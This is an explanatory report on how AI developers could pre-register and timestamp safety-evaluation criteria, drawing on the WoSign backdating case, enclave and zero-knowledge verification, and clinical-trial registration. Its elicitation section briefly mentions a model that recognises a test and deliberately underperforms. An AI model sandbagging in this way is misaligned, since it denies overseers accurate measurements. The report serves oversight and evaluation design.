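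Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company hash every document it creates and have the day's list of hashes timestamped each evening, before anyone knows which documents will turn out to be awkward. If a developer did this with its test logs, a rehearsal run on 3 March would appear on that day's list, making it harder to hide. To leave it out, someone would have to decide to hide the result on the day it arrived, or arrange beforehand to run sensitive tests without logging them.

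### A trusted dater that lied

In 2016, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority trusted by every major browser, had been backdating certificates. Certificate authorities sign the digital certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Many certificates relied on an ageing hash function, SHA-1, and the industry had banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate with a start date on or after that day, but the certificate authorities set the start dates themselves.

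The first clue came from StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority that WoSign had quietly bought. A researcher changed one parameter in a request to StartCom's automatic service and received two WoSign certificates that used SHA-1 and were dated 20 December 2015. The report reached Mozilla's public forum on 1 July 2016, according to Wilson's *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date*.

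Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* reports that public archives held 62 certificates dated 20 December, a Sunday. WoSign otherwise issued this type of certificate almost entirely during office hours on Chinese working days, so regularly that Mozilla's investigators could see the lunch break in the issuance times. The 62 certificates were spread over the full 24 hours.

Stronger evidence came from six certificates that also contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits a draft certificate to a log, receives a signed timestamp and embeds it in the final version before signing. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists one certificate dated 20 December with an embedded timestamp of 18 January. Like a beacon value, the timestamp could not have been known in advance, so WoSign must have signed the certificate on or after 18 January.

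The other certificates contained nothing of the kind. Alkemade (2016), who did much of the analysis, wrote that he could not offer hard cryptographic proof that they had not existed on the stated date, and feared that nothing could. The investigators had to rely on patterns and motives. Tyro, an Australian payments company, had a SHA-1 certificate that expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a replacement from StartCom appeared in a public log, dated 20 December 2015. Mozilla thought it more likely that StartCom had backdated the replacement to avoid the public process for granting exceptions to the ban than that Tyro had bought it six months early, from a supplier it had never used, on a day when StartCom's website was closed.

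WoSign at first admitted to only eight backdated certificates and blamed the six with embedded timestamps on delays and a software bug. It later admitted to backdating 64, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). SecurityWeek reported that the chief executive, who had approved them, lost his post. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject both companies' certificates dated after 21 October, and that Mozilla would no longer accept audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's failings. Google (2016) also concluded that WoSign had knowingly broken the rules, and Chrome stopped trusting the companies' remaining certificates in 2017.

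Mozilla's sanction still depended on certificate start dates, which WoSign could choose, so Mozilla added that any further backdating would end all trust immediately and permanently. For readmission, *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (Wilson, 2016) required every certificate to include timestamps from at least two logs, one run by Google and one run by neither Google nor WoSign. AI developers could adopt a similar rule by having every plan stamped by two services that they do not own and do not pay through the same contract. WoSign had customers who wanted false dates, and its auditors did not stop the backdating. Investigators caught it because other organisations kept records that WoSign could not edit.

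### Opening only the convenient file

A developer can also abuse commitments without a false date or a dishonest authority. For example, it could write three plans before the test, with limits of 20%, 30% and 40%, and publish a hash of each. If the model then solves 12 of the 50 tasks, or 24%, the developer can reveal the 30% plan and announce that the model stayed under a limit fixed in advance. The hash matches and the timestamp is genuine. The other two hashes look like random characters, so outsiders can't tell whether they belong to plans with different limits, plans for other models or nothing at all.

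If the developer posts its hashes in scattered places, outsiders may not even know how many there are. Haber and Stornetta began their paper with the old remedy, a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and no blanks. A registry for safety criteria could work on the same principle, with three rules:

- each model gets one numbered entry, and a commitment made anywhere else doesn't count;
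- the developer must open the entry by a fixed date, whatever the result;
- an entry that the developer fails to open counts as a failed test.

The numbering is easy to automate. *VTL* (2026), another draft internet standard, gives each batch of records a serial number and the hash of the previous batch, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It also lets the owner open only part of a batch in a dispute, which suits shipping data but would be a bad idea for safety limits.

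Anthropic's ledger of security flaws partly solves this problem. The company never removes a hash, and withdrawn entries stay visible with their dates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). But if the company withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers never see its contents. That is reasonable for a mistaken bug report, but in a registry of safety limits it would let the developer withdraw the 20% and 40% files without revealing their contents, so withdrawn entries would have to be opened too.

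The registry must count tests as well as plans. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes an auditing method for AI research agents in which starting an audit uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if the audit never finishes. An auditor who abandons a run that is going badly therefore has less of the allowance left for the next one. A safety registry would also need a firm definition of "one model". Otherwise, developers who train many checkpoints could register each under its own name with its own limit, then release whichever one passed. Medical trial registries face a similar problem with split or renamed studies.

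### Tying the result to the released model

A reliable date on a good evaluation plan is still of little use if the developer tests one model and releases another. The obvious safeguard is to publish a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) both at the test and at release. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a commitment to a private model prevents such a switch after an audit. Anyone can check the hash if the weights are public, but if the model is closed, outsiders have only the developer's word that the hash belongs to the model answering their questions.

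Attested hardware could replace the developer's word that the tested and deployed models match. Some chips can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes whatever it loads and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that using attestation to compare models this way was one to four years from being feasible.

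*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which an auditor sends encrypted test code and data to an enclave, and the developer sends its encrypted model. Neither side sees the other's files. The enclave runs the test, signs a record that links the result to hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes the record in a transparency log. A user can later ask a second enclave to confirm that the model answering a prompt has the same hash as the model in the log.

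They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Their enclaves could not use graphics chips (GPUs), so the test was slow and expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. They also had to compress the model, which reduced its accuracy on one standard benchmark to 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. For a safety test, this drop could matter more than the cost. If a developer tests the compressed version and releases the full one, the released model may exceed a safety limit that the tested one stayed within.

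GPUs with enclave support have since removed most of the slowdown. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. In November 2026, *Double Blind Evals* reported the first test of this kind in which a benchmark's makers evaluated a proprietary frontier model. Models too large for one machine need enclaves that span many machines, which the researchers describe as the next milestone.

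An enclave can also have its results timestamped as it produces them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design in which the enclave hashes its input and output, obtains an RFC 3161 timestamp and signs all of it before any data leaves. This makes it harder to hold back a result and date it later, although the developer could still have tested the same model on its own machines first. Everyone must also trust the chip's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which signature to trust, but breaking any one of the enclaves would then be enough to leak the model.

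Zero-knowledge proofs need no special hardware. They let anyone check that a computation on secret inputs gave a stated output, without learning the inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used them to show that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a given score. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which deals with proofs about training, the developer computes the commitment to a model's weights once and reuses it in later audits.

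The main obstacle has been proving time. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called the method impractical and repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days. The estimate assumes that each token requires its own 803-second proof of a pass through the model. But *Sable* (2026) gives a proving time per token for the same system, zkLLM, which implies that one pass covers about 2,000 tokens. If so, proving a finished answer would take minutes. *Sable* also introduces a faster system and compares it with another, FlashProve. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) report times for smaller models.

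| Model | System | Time to produce the proof | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large | General-purpose processor, 32 threads | 104, 222 and 526 seconds for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama-2-7B | zkLLM | 388 seconds for one inference | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Llama-2-13B | zkLLM | 30.2 picoseconds per parameter and token | *Sable* |
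| Qwen2.5-32B | Sable | 0.48–0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token | *Sable* |
| A much larger model that uses only part of its network for each token | FlashProve | 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token | *Sable* |

Some of Sable's advantage over zkLLM comes from a faster GPU. A developer of closed models would insist on concealing the weights, which FlashProve does but Sable does not yet do.

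Suppose the 50 hazardous tasks take 10,000 tokens each and the model uses 100 billion parameters for every token. At zkLLM's rate, a proof of the whole test would take about 17 days on one GPU. At FlashProve's rate it would take about eight hours, which a developer could easily fit in before a release. The FlashProve estimate is probably too low, because its rate comes from texts of about 1,000 tokens and longer texts need more work per token.

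Developers could save time by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks only a sample of a model's layers and has scaled to Llama-2-70B, though only in a single run. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but it relies on assumptions about the models instead of the usual cryptographic guarantees. Those assumptions may be enough to catch an accidental mix-up between two checkpoints, but a developer that deliberately substituted a model would have good reason to look for cases where they fail.

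## What registration achieved in medicine and psychology

A drug company that tests its own drug, like an AI developer that tests its own model, hopes for a particular result and writes the report. For more than two decades, medicine has tried to limit the harm from this conflict of interest by having researchers publicly record, before they enrol a patient, what they will measure. Psychologists later adopted a looser version. Registration has made retrofitting much easier to catch in both fields but has not ended it, partly because few people check and partly because the journals that could punish it often don't.

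### How a trial registry works

A researcher who plans a trial sends the registry a description that includes the start date and the outcomes the trial will measure, such as strokes or deaths. Researchers use the primary outcome to judge whether the treatment worked, and the other outcomes are secondary. The registry dates the entry, gives it a number and publishes it. Researchers may update an entry at any time, but World Health Organization standards require the registry to keep a public audit trail (Holst and Carlisle, 2024, *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*). Anyone can therefore look up what the entry contained on an earlier date.

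Naming a primary outcome in advance matters because of chance. Suppose a trial measures 12 outcomes of a drug that does nothing. Under the usual statistical test, each outcome still has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 26%.

Real outcomes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a researcher who can pick the primary outcome afterwards will still find a benefit far more than 2.5% of the time. Outcome switching means reporting a different primary outcome from the one registered before the study. A developer that swapped one capability test for another after seeing the scores would be doing the same thing.

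Congress created the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, through a 1997 law, but registration was still largely voluntary in 2004. That September, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial only if researchers had registered it by the time they began enrolling patients. ICMJE (2005) confirmed that the rule covered trials recruiting from 1 July 2005. The editors had leverage because researchers' careers depend on publication. A 2007 US law then required certain trials to be registered within 21 days after the first patient enrols. This grace period probably does little harm in medicine, because few results are usually available three weeks into a trial.

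### Fewer trials that find a benefit

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

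In 12 of the 25 later trials, some measure of heart health other than the primary outcome improved significantly. Without registration, the researchers might have made that measure the primary outcome, and the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo before and after (60% and 64%), so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Selective publication would have produced more positive results, not fewer. Other explanations were harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the link with registration causal.

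According to the listed start dates, 12 of the 25 later trials were first funded in 1996 or earlier, before Congress had passed the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, so most of those 12 were probably under way before anyone could register them. Their researchers may still have registered before seeing any results, but that is a weaker safeguard than registering before enrolling the first patient. Registration probably contributed to the fall in positive results, but this comparison can't isolate its effect, because the funder had also begun to supervise its trials more closely.

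### Outcomes that change before publication

Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, examined 323 trials from leading journals, all indexed in 2008. Researchers had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended in only 147 of them (45.5%). Of these 147 trials, 46 (31%) had a published primary outcome that differed from the registered one. They could determine how the discrepancy affected the results in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

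In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) studied how journals would respond when told that a published trial had departed from its plan without saying so. They compared every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with its protocol, or with its registry entry if no protocol was public. Checking each trial took them between one and seven hours. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58.

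| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal (The BMJ)* | 3 | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to print a letter, and *The BMJ* published the two letters it received only as online comments. The *New England Journal*'s editors responded that any interested reader could compare the documents. *JAMA*'s editors thought inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the registries. The *Annals* editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and complained that registry entries were often vague or out of date.

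The editors' concern about the quality of the registry entries was reasonable. The figure of 58 also makes the problem look worse than it was, because it includes trials that left out only a secondary outcome. Thirteen papers left out a registered primary outcome altogether. But when the registry entry is the only public plan and a paper departs from it without saying so, readers can't tell whether the change was a sensible correction or outcome switching.

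Researchers can also edit the registry entry to match the paper. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined the saved versions of the registry entries for 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. In 131 cases, the registered primary outcome was changed after the results had been published. The study then compared entries and papers for a random sample of 292 trials and found that the primary outcome had changed at some point in 161 (55%). Many of these changes were small, such as a new time of measurement, but in 67 trials (23%) the researchers had added, dropped, promoted or demoted a primary outcome. In 41 trials (14%), the latest entry agreed with the paper and only the older versions showed the change. This resembles silently editing a safety policy on a web page, except that the registry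 keeps the old text.

### Registering late and moving the start date

Nobody can learn a trial's result before the first patient enrols, so registering before enrolment guarantees that the criterion came before the result (*c* < *r*). Registering later does not guarantee this order.

Many researchers miss that deadline. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 64% of trials met it overall, with the share rising from 52% of trials completed in 2014 to 71% of those completed in 2017. In *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, Pscheidl, Weber and colleagues (2025) looked at 188 trials of COVID-19 treatments and could confirm advance registration for 58%. Another 27% had registered late or not at all, and the remaining 15% had missing or inconsistent dates.

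*Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) covers 176 trials submitted between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Researchers had registered 146 of these late, by a median of 193 days. In 2021 the journal began asking authors whether their registration was prospective. Of the 72 late registrants who answered, 60 wrongly said it was, though some may have misunderstood the question or confused registration with ethical approval. *The BMJ* published only one of the 176 trials, but other journals published 154 more. Of the 155 published trials, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE rule, which the ICMJE has no mechanism to enforce.

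A researcher can also disguise a late registration by forward-dating, which means moving the trial's recorded start date to after the registration date. Suppose a trial enrols its first patient on 1 March and the researcher registers it on 1 June. If the researcher later changes the start date in the registry to 15 June, the current entry shows a trial registered two weeks before it began.

Holst and Carlisle searched for this pattern in 11,908 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2015 and found it in 235, or 2%. In 158 of these (67%), researchers had changed the start date after the trial was over, when they should already have known when it began. Among other late-registered trials with a changed start date, only 9% had their latest change after completion. Twelve of the 113 papers from the 235 trials explicitly claimed prospective registration. Holst and Carlisle do not allege fraud,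 because start dates in the registry are moved both earlier and later, and some of the changes may be honest corrections. But changes to late-registered trials more often moved the start date later, especially to just after registration.

They could detect the pattern only because the registry had kept the old versions. The usual tools for downloading registry data in bulk left out this history, so they had to use software written for the project. Entries had 6.5 versions on average, and one had 180. Blanco and colleagues took enrolment dates from the authors' manuscripts instead of the registry because they knew that some researchers alter the registered date.

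Duplicate registry entries are a related weakness. Pscheidl and colleagues found that 60 of 176 registered COVID-19 trials had more than one entry, and in 45 of those cases the published report left out at least one. The duplication may be innocent, since a trial in several countries may have to register in each. But a researcher with two entries can cite whichever fits the results better. Goldacre and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of outcomes, all from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

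### Plans too vague to break

A plan can be written early and dated honestly but still be compatible with almost any result. If the registered primary outcome is "cardiovascular health", a paper on blood pressure fits it as well as a paper on heart attacks. In 42 of the 323 trials that Mathieu and colleagues examined, the registry entry had an unclear primary outcome or none.

One of COMPare's disputes with the *New England Journal* was over the wording of a registered outcome. The editors insisted that a paper on hepatitis C had reported a registered outcome, the amount of virus at week four. But the researchers had registered a measurement four weeks after treatment ended, and the paper reported one from the fourth week of treatment. Goldacre and colleagues could show the difference because the registered wording was exact. If the entry had only said "at four weeks", both readings would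 have been defensible.

Psychologists' plans have similar gaps. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues asked whether someone could properly carry out each of 300 pre-registered studies from its plan alone. The plans often lacked the necessary detail, though those written on more comprehensive templates were usually better. Researchers also frequently departed from their plans without saying so, mainly in data collection, statistical models and the rules for excluding data. Without an exclusion rule, an AI developer could likewise discard tasks with unwelcome results after a test.

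*Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023) compared 459 pre-registrations with the articles that followed. More than half of the studies omitted a registered hypothesis, and more than half added a new one. The researchers did not find sufficient evidence that the added hypotheses were more likely to be statistically significant, so some of the mismatch may be carelessness rather than cheating. *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports a similar problem in sports science, where over two-thirds of pre-registered articles contained hypotheses that were not in the plan.

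### Registered reports

In ordinary pre-registration, psychologists upload a plan to a public site and refer to it in their paper. For a registered report, they submit the plan to a journal. Before anyone collects data, outside reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to accept the study. Publication then doesn't depend on whether the result is positive.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared registered reports with a random sample of 152 standard psychology papers. The standard papers reported support for their first hypothesis 96% of the time, and the registered reports only 44% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because researchers reserve registered reports for ideas they doubt. The gap also combines the effect of holding researchers to a plan with the effect of stopping journals from rejecting papers for dull results.

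Ordinary pre-registration does only the first of these, and its effect seems to be much smaller. When researchers matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, the shares of positive results were 69% and 68%. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, but adjusting for sample size made no difference. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers counted nearly every result in the unregistered papers, which probably lowered that group's figure. Still, it provides no evidence that uploading a plan achieves what a registered report does.

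A likely reason is that nobody has to look at an uploaded plan. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 pre-registered articles in PLOS journals. Only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the pre-registration in their reports, and 10% discussed how it related to the final paper.

### When the plan turns out to be wrong

Critics of registration object that a fixed plan stops researchers from learning as they go. The *Annals* editors rightly told COMPare that pre-specified outcomes can be "suboptimal or wrong". A trial team may discover halfway through that a blood test is unreliable, just as AI evaluators may find errors in a benchmark's answer key.

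The usual reply is that researchers may depart from a plan if they disclose it. CONSORT, a reporting standard for trials, lets authors change outcomes after a trial has begun if they report and explain the change. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted declared changes as correct reporting. They also added two outcomes to their own study at the end and disclosed this. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* calls the idea that a plan traps researchers a common misconception, and argues that departing from a plan can often improve a study.

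This answers the objection in principle, but authors seldom keep their side of the bargain.

| What authors should have disclosed | How often they did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes added to trials in five leading journals | 13.7% of added outcomes | Goldacre and colleagues |
| A changed primary outcome in German university trials | 2 of 161 trials | Holst and colleagues |
| A start date moved to after registration | 0 of 113 papers | Holst and Carlisle |
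| Missing or late registration of trials once submitted to *The BMJ* | 24 of 155 papers | Blanco and colleagues |

The record in psychology is also poor. In the autism review, authors followed the plan or disclosed every departure in only four papers (28%). The figure was 18% in an earlier sample from *Psychological Science*. There are some signs of progress, since the 24 disclosures Blanco and colleagues counted amount to 15%, up from 2.9% in an earlier study of submissions to the same journal.

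Disclosing a change also doesn't make the new outcome as trustworthy as the old one. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge authors' reasons for changing outcomes, so a team that switched to a flattering outcome and admitted it would have passed their check. Readers would know to discount the result, but not by how much unless the team also reported the result for the original outcome. An AI developer that had raised its limit from 20% to 30% could do this in one sentence by reporting that the model scored 24%, which fails the old limit and passes the new one.

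### From trials to model releases

A registry for AI evaluations could copy most of this system by dating entries, keeping every version and comparing versions automatically. Checking might be easier than in medicine because there are so few releases. At COMPare's slowest pace of seven hours each, one person could check 40 releases in seven weeks. Checking would need to be someone's job, because reviewers and editors who could have done it as part of their ordinary work mostly didn't.

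The start date is much harder to apply to AI. A drug company can't easily rehearse a large trial in secret, because it needs hundreds of patients and the doctors who treat them, and the results take months or years. An AI developer owns the model and can rehearse a test overnight, as often as it likes, before registering anything. The 21-day grace period for registration under American law would also be far too long. The developer in the earlier example could fail its own test on 3 March, loosen the limit on 10 March and release the model on 12 March, all before the registration deadline.

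Medical journals can reject papers and drug regulators can reject drugs, but AI developers publish system cards on their own websites and, apart from a few recent laws, mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. The ICMJE rule put pressure on researchers because they needed the journals, yet most of the late registrants that *The BMJ* rejected found another publisher. A registry that developers could ignore without consequence would probably do worse.

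Finally, researchers who test a drug usually hope to find an effect, while a developer that tests for dangerous abilities hopes to find nothing. Registration makes it harder for the researchers to search a dozen outcomes for an effect. Of the 25 later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's comparison, 22 had null results, which must have disappointed many of the investigators. A developer would welcome such results and could produce them by testing half-heartedly. A registered threshold would not prevent this unless the plan also specified how hard the developer had to try to elicit the ability.

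## What a pre-registered safety criterion must contain

A developer that registers a limit of 20%, as in the earlier example of 10 hazardous tasks out of 50, can still change almost everything else about the test, including which version of the model takes it, how many attempts the model gets and what counts as solving a task. A full criterion fixes ten things, and the developer can exploit any that it leaves out.

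| Item | Example of a registered entry | What the developer could do afterwards without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The version with this hash, which is also the version for release | Test several versions and report one that passed |
| Task set | These 50 tasks, under a published hash | Drop solved tasks as "unrepresentative" |
| Elicitation budget | Web search, a code interpreter and 2 million tokens per attempt | Call a half-hearted test adequate |
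| Number of attempts | Ten per task, with one success enough | Report the first attempt or the average |
| Scoring | This grading script, with two outside experts for unclear answers | Regrade borderline answers as failures |
| Threshold | 20% of tasks | Pick a limit just above the score |
| Uncertainty and failed runs | The 95% upper bound must not exceed 20%; a run that crashes twice counts as a success for the model | Choose the statistic that passes, or ignore crashes |
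| Who decides | A named person outside the product team | Give the decision to somebody who favours release |
| What follows | No release until new safeguards pass a second registered test | Treat the failure as one consideration among many |
| Deviations | A dated explanation of each change, with the result under the original plan | Present the altered test as the planned one |

### The model, the tasks and the effort

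Even naming the model takes some care. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, the researchers' program compared the model identifier returned with every answer to the one in the plan, and stopped if they differed. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. A developer testing its own model can register a hash of the weights, which is harder to get wrong than a name.

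The tasks are usually safe stand-ins for dangerous activities, such as building a weapon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a model's failure on such a task is reassuring only if the dangerous activity requires the same ability. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify assumptions of this kind, and to have outside experts review them. Registration doesn't replace that review, because it stops a developer from swapping tasks after the test but not from registering irrelevant ones.

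Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. A token budget is easy to register, but testers can use a large one badly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends trying the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability, and notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how well the procedure works on them. A plan could specify that the test counts only if the reference model solves at least 40 of the 50 tasks under the procedure. This would expose poor elicitation, but not a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

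The number of attempts can change the verdict by itself. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving any task on a single attempt. With one attempt per task, it solves two or three of the 50 on average, well within the limit. If it gets ten independent attempts per task and needs only one success, its chance of solving each task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%, and it solves about 20 on average.

The plan must also specify how many successful attempts are needed to exceed a limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models on a simulated cyberattack called TLO. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both would exceed a limit that requires one completion, but only Mythos Preview would exceed one that requires a majority.

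### Scoring and the statistical rule

Developers often have to combine scores from several kinds of task. Suppose a model solves 2 of 40 chemistry tasks and 5 of 10 biology tasks. Pooling the tasks gives 7 out of 50, or 14%, which passes. Averaging the two subjects' rates, 5% and 50%, gives 27.5%, which fails. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a study of when reasoning models can stop early, committed in advance to the second method. One of its three mathematics benchmarks supplied 100 problems per run and the others only 8 and 6, so pooling would have made the outcome depend mostly on the largest benchmark.

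Even the pooled score of 14% passes only under some statistical rules. Fifty tasks are a small sample, and the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind may be higher. A cautious evaluator would use the one-sided 95% upper bound. This is the true rate *p* at which a model would have only a 5% chance of solving 7 tasks or fewer:

∑ₖ₌₀⁷ C(50, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

The upper bound is about 25%, so the result is over the 20% limit if the developer uses the upper bound and under it if they use the score itself. If the plan doesn't say which to use, the developer can choose after seeing the score.

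| Rule for a 20% limit | Most tasks the model can solve and still pass |
|---|---|
| The upper bound must not exceed 20% | 5 of 50 |
| The score must not exceed 20% | 10 of 50 |
| The model fails only if the 95% lower bound exceeds 20% | 15 of 50 |

The third rule puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. Under this rule, the result of 12 solved tasks, which exceeded the limit in the original example, would pass.

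The strictest rule also stops some models that are well within the limit. A model with a true rate of 10% would fail it 38% of the time. If the test were enlarged to 200 tasks, the same model would pass about 99% of the time, and the rule would be no more likely to pass a dangerous model.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but test designers often write many variations on one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the standard correction. With *m* tasks per template and a correlation of *ρ* between them, *n* tasks are worth only

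*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. If *m* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.1, 50 tasks are worth about 26. The plan should also say what it counts. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 said that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report didn't say how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so the missing figure was the more relevant one.

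The criterion must also state how to score runs that crash. If a model solves 9 of 50 tasks and crashes on 3 others, its score is 18% if crashes count as failures, 19% if the developer excludes them, and 24% if they count as successes. Counting crashes as successes is the strictest rule, and it gives the developer a reason to fix them.

A developer that has left several of these choices open can try different combinations until one passes, like a researcher choosing among 12 trial outcomes. If each of *m* independent analyses passes with probability *q*, the chance that at least one does is

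1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If five independent analyses each have a 20% chance of giving a favorable result, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Real analyses are correlated, as trial outcomes are, which lowers the figure. If they always agreed, it would be 20%.

The simplest protection is to register one main analysis. An alternative is to register several and require the model to pass all of them. Scientists usually correct for multiple analyses by demanding stronger evidence from each, to avoid false alarms. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn against strict corrections in tests of dangerous abilities, where missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend reporting results with and without correction.

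### Who decides and what follows

A criterion should name the person who settles disputes about its wording. OpenAI and the Midas Project could argue over GPT-5.3-Codex because nobody had that job. The person doesn't need to be a technical expert, but shouldn't be someone whose bonus depends on the launch date.

The criterion must also state what happens when a model reaches a limit. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability, added safeguards and launched a "Trusted Access" programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that this result triggered no action under Anthropic's framework, which had no cyber threshold. Any precautions Anthropic took were therefore voluntary. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators define "red lines" at which development must stop and "yellow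 lines" beyond which it may continue only with extreme caution.

Developers can also commit in advance to how they will interpret their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks them at a minimum to state which results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. This is useful when a developer relies on several tests and its own judgement rather than a single score, because it can still write down in advance what would persuade it that the model is dangerous.

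Finally, the plan should say what happens if the results fall short. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* promised not to relax its three pass marks and to report the outcome whatever it was. It reported that no method met the strictest mark. It also disclosed that the plan had only been hashed in the project's own repository, not deposited with an outside registry.

### The PREP-Eval protocol

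The most detailed guide to registering an AI evaluation comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. Their protocol has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluators state the purpose of the test, what they will measure, what would count as success and how much uncertainty they will accept. They also list their resources and the main risks to the project.
2. **Evaluation design.** They compare the available methods, justify their choice and specify the analysis.
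3. **Project plan.** They write a schedule, ask colleagues to review it and submit everything so far to a timestamped repository. This is the pre-registration.
4. **Data collection.** They run a pilot, then the full test, and clean the data.
5. **Data analysis.** They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions and review.** They interpret the results, decide what to do next and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

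Registration can be public or private. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages people from "registering" a study they have already finished, because reviewers may ask for changes. Someone who already has the results can't easily agree to a different test.

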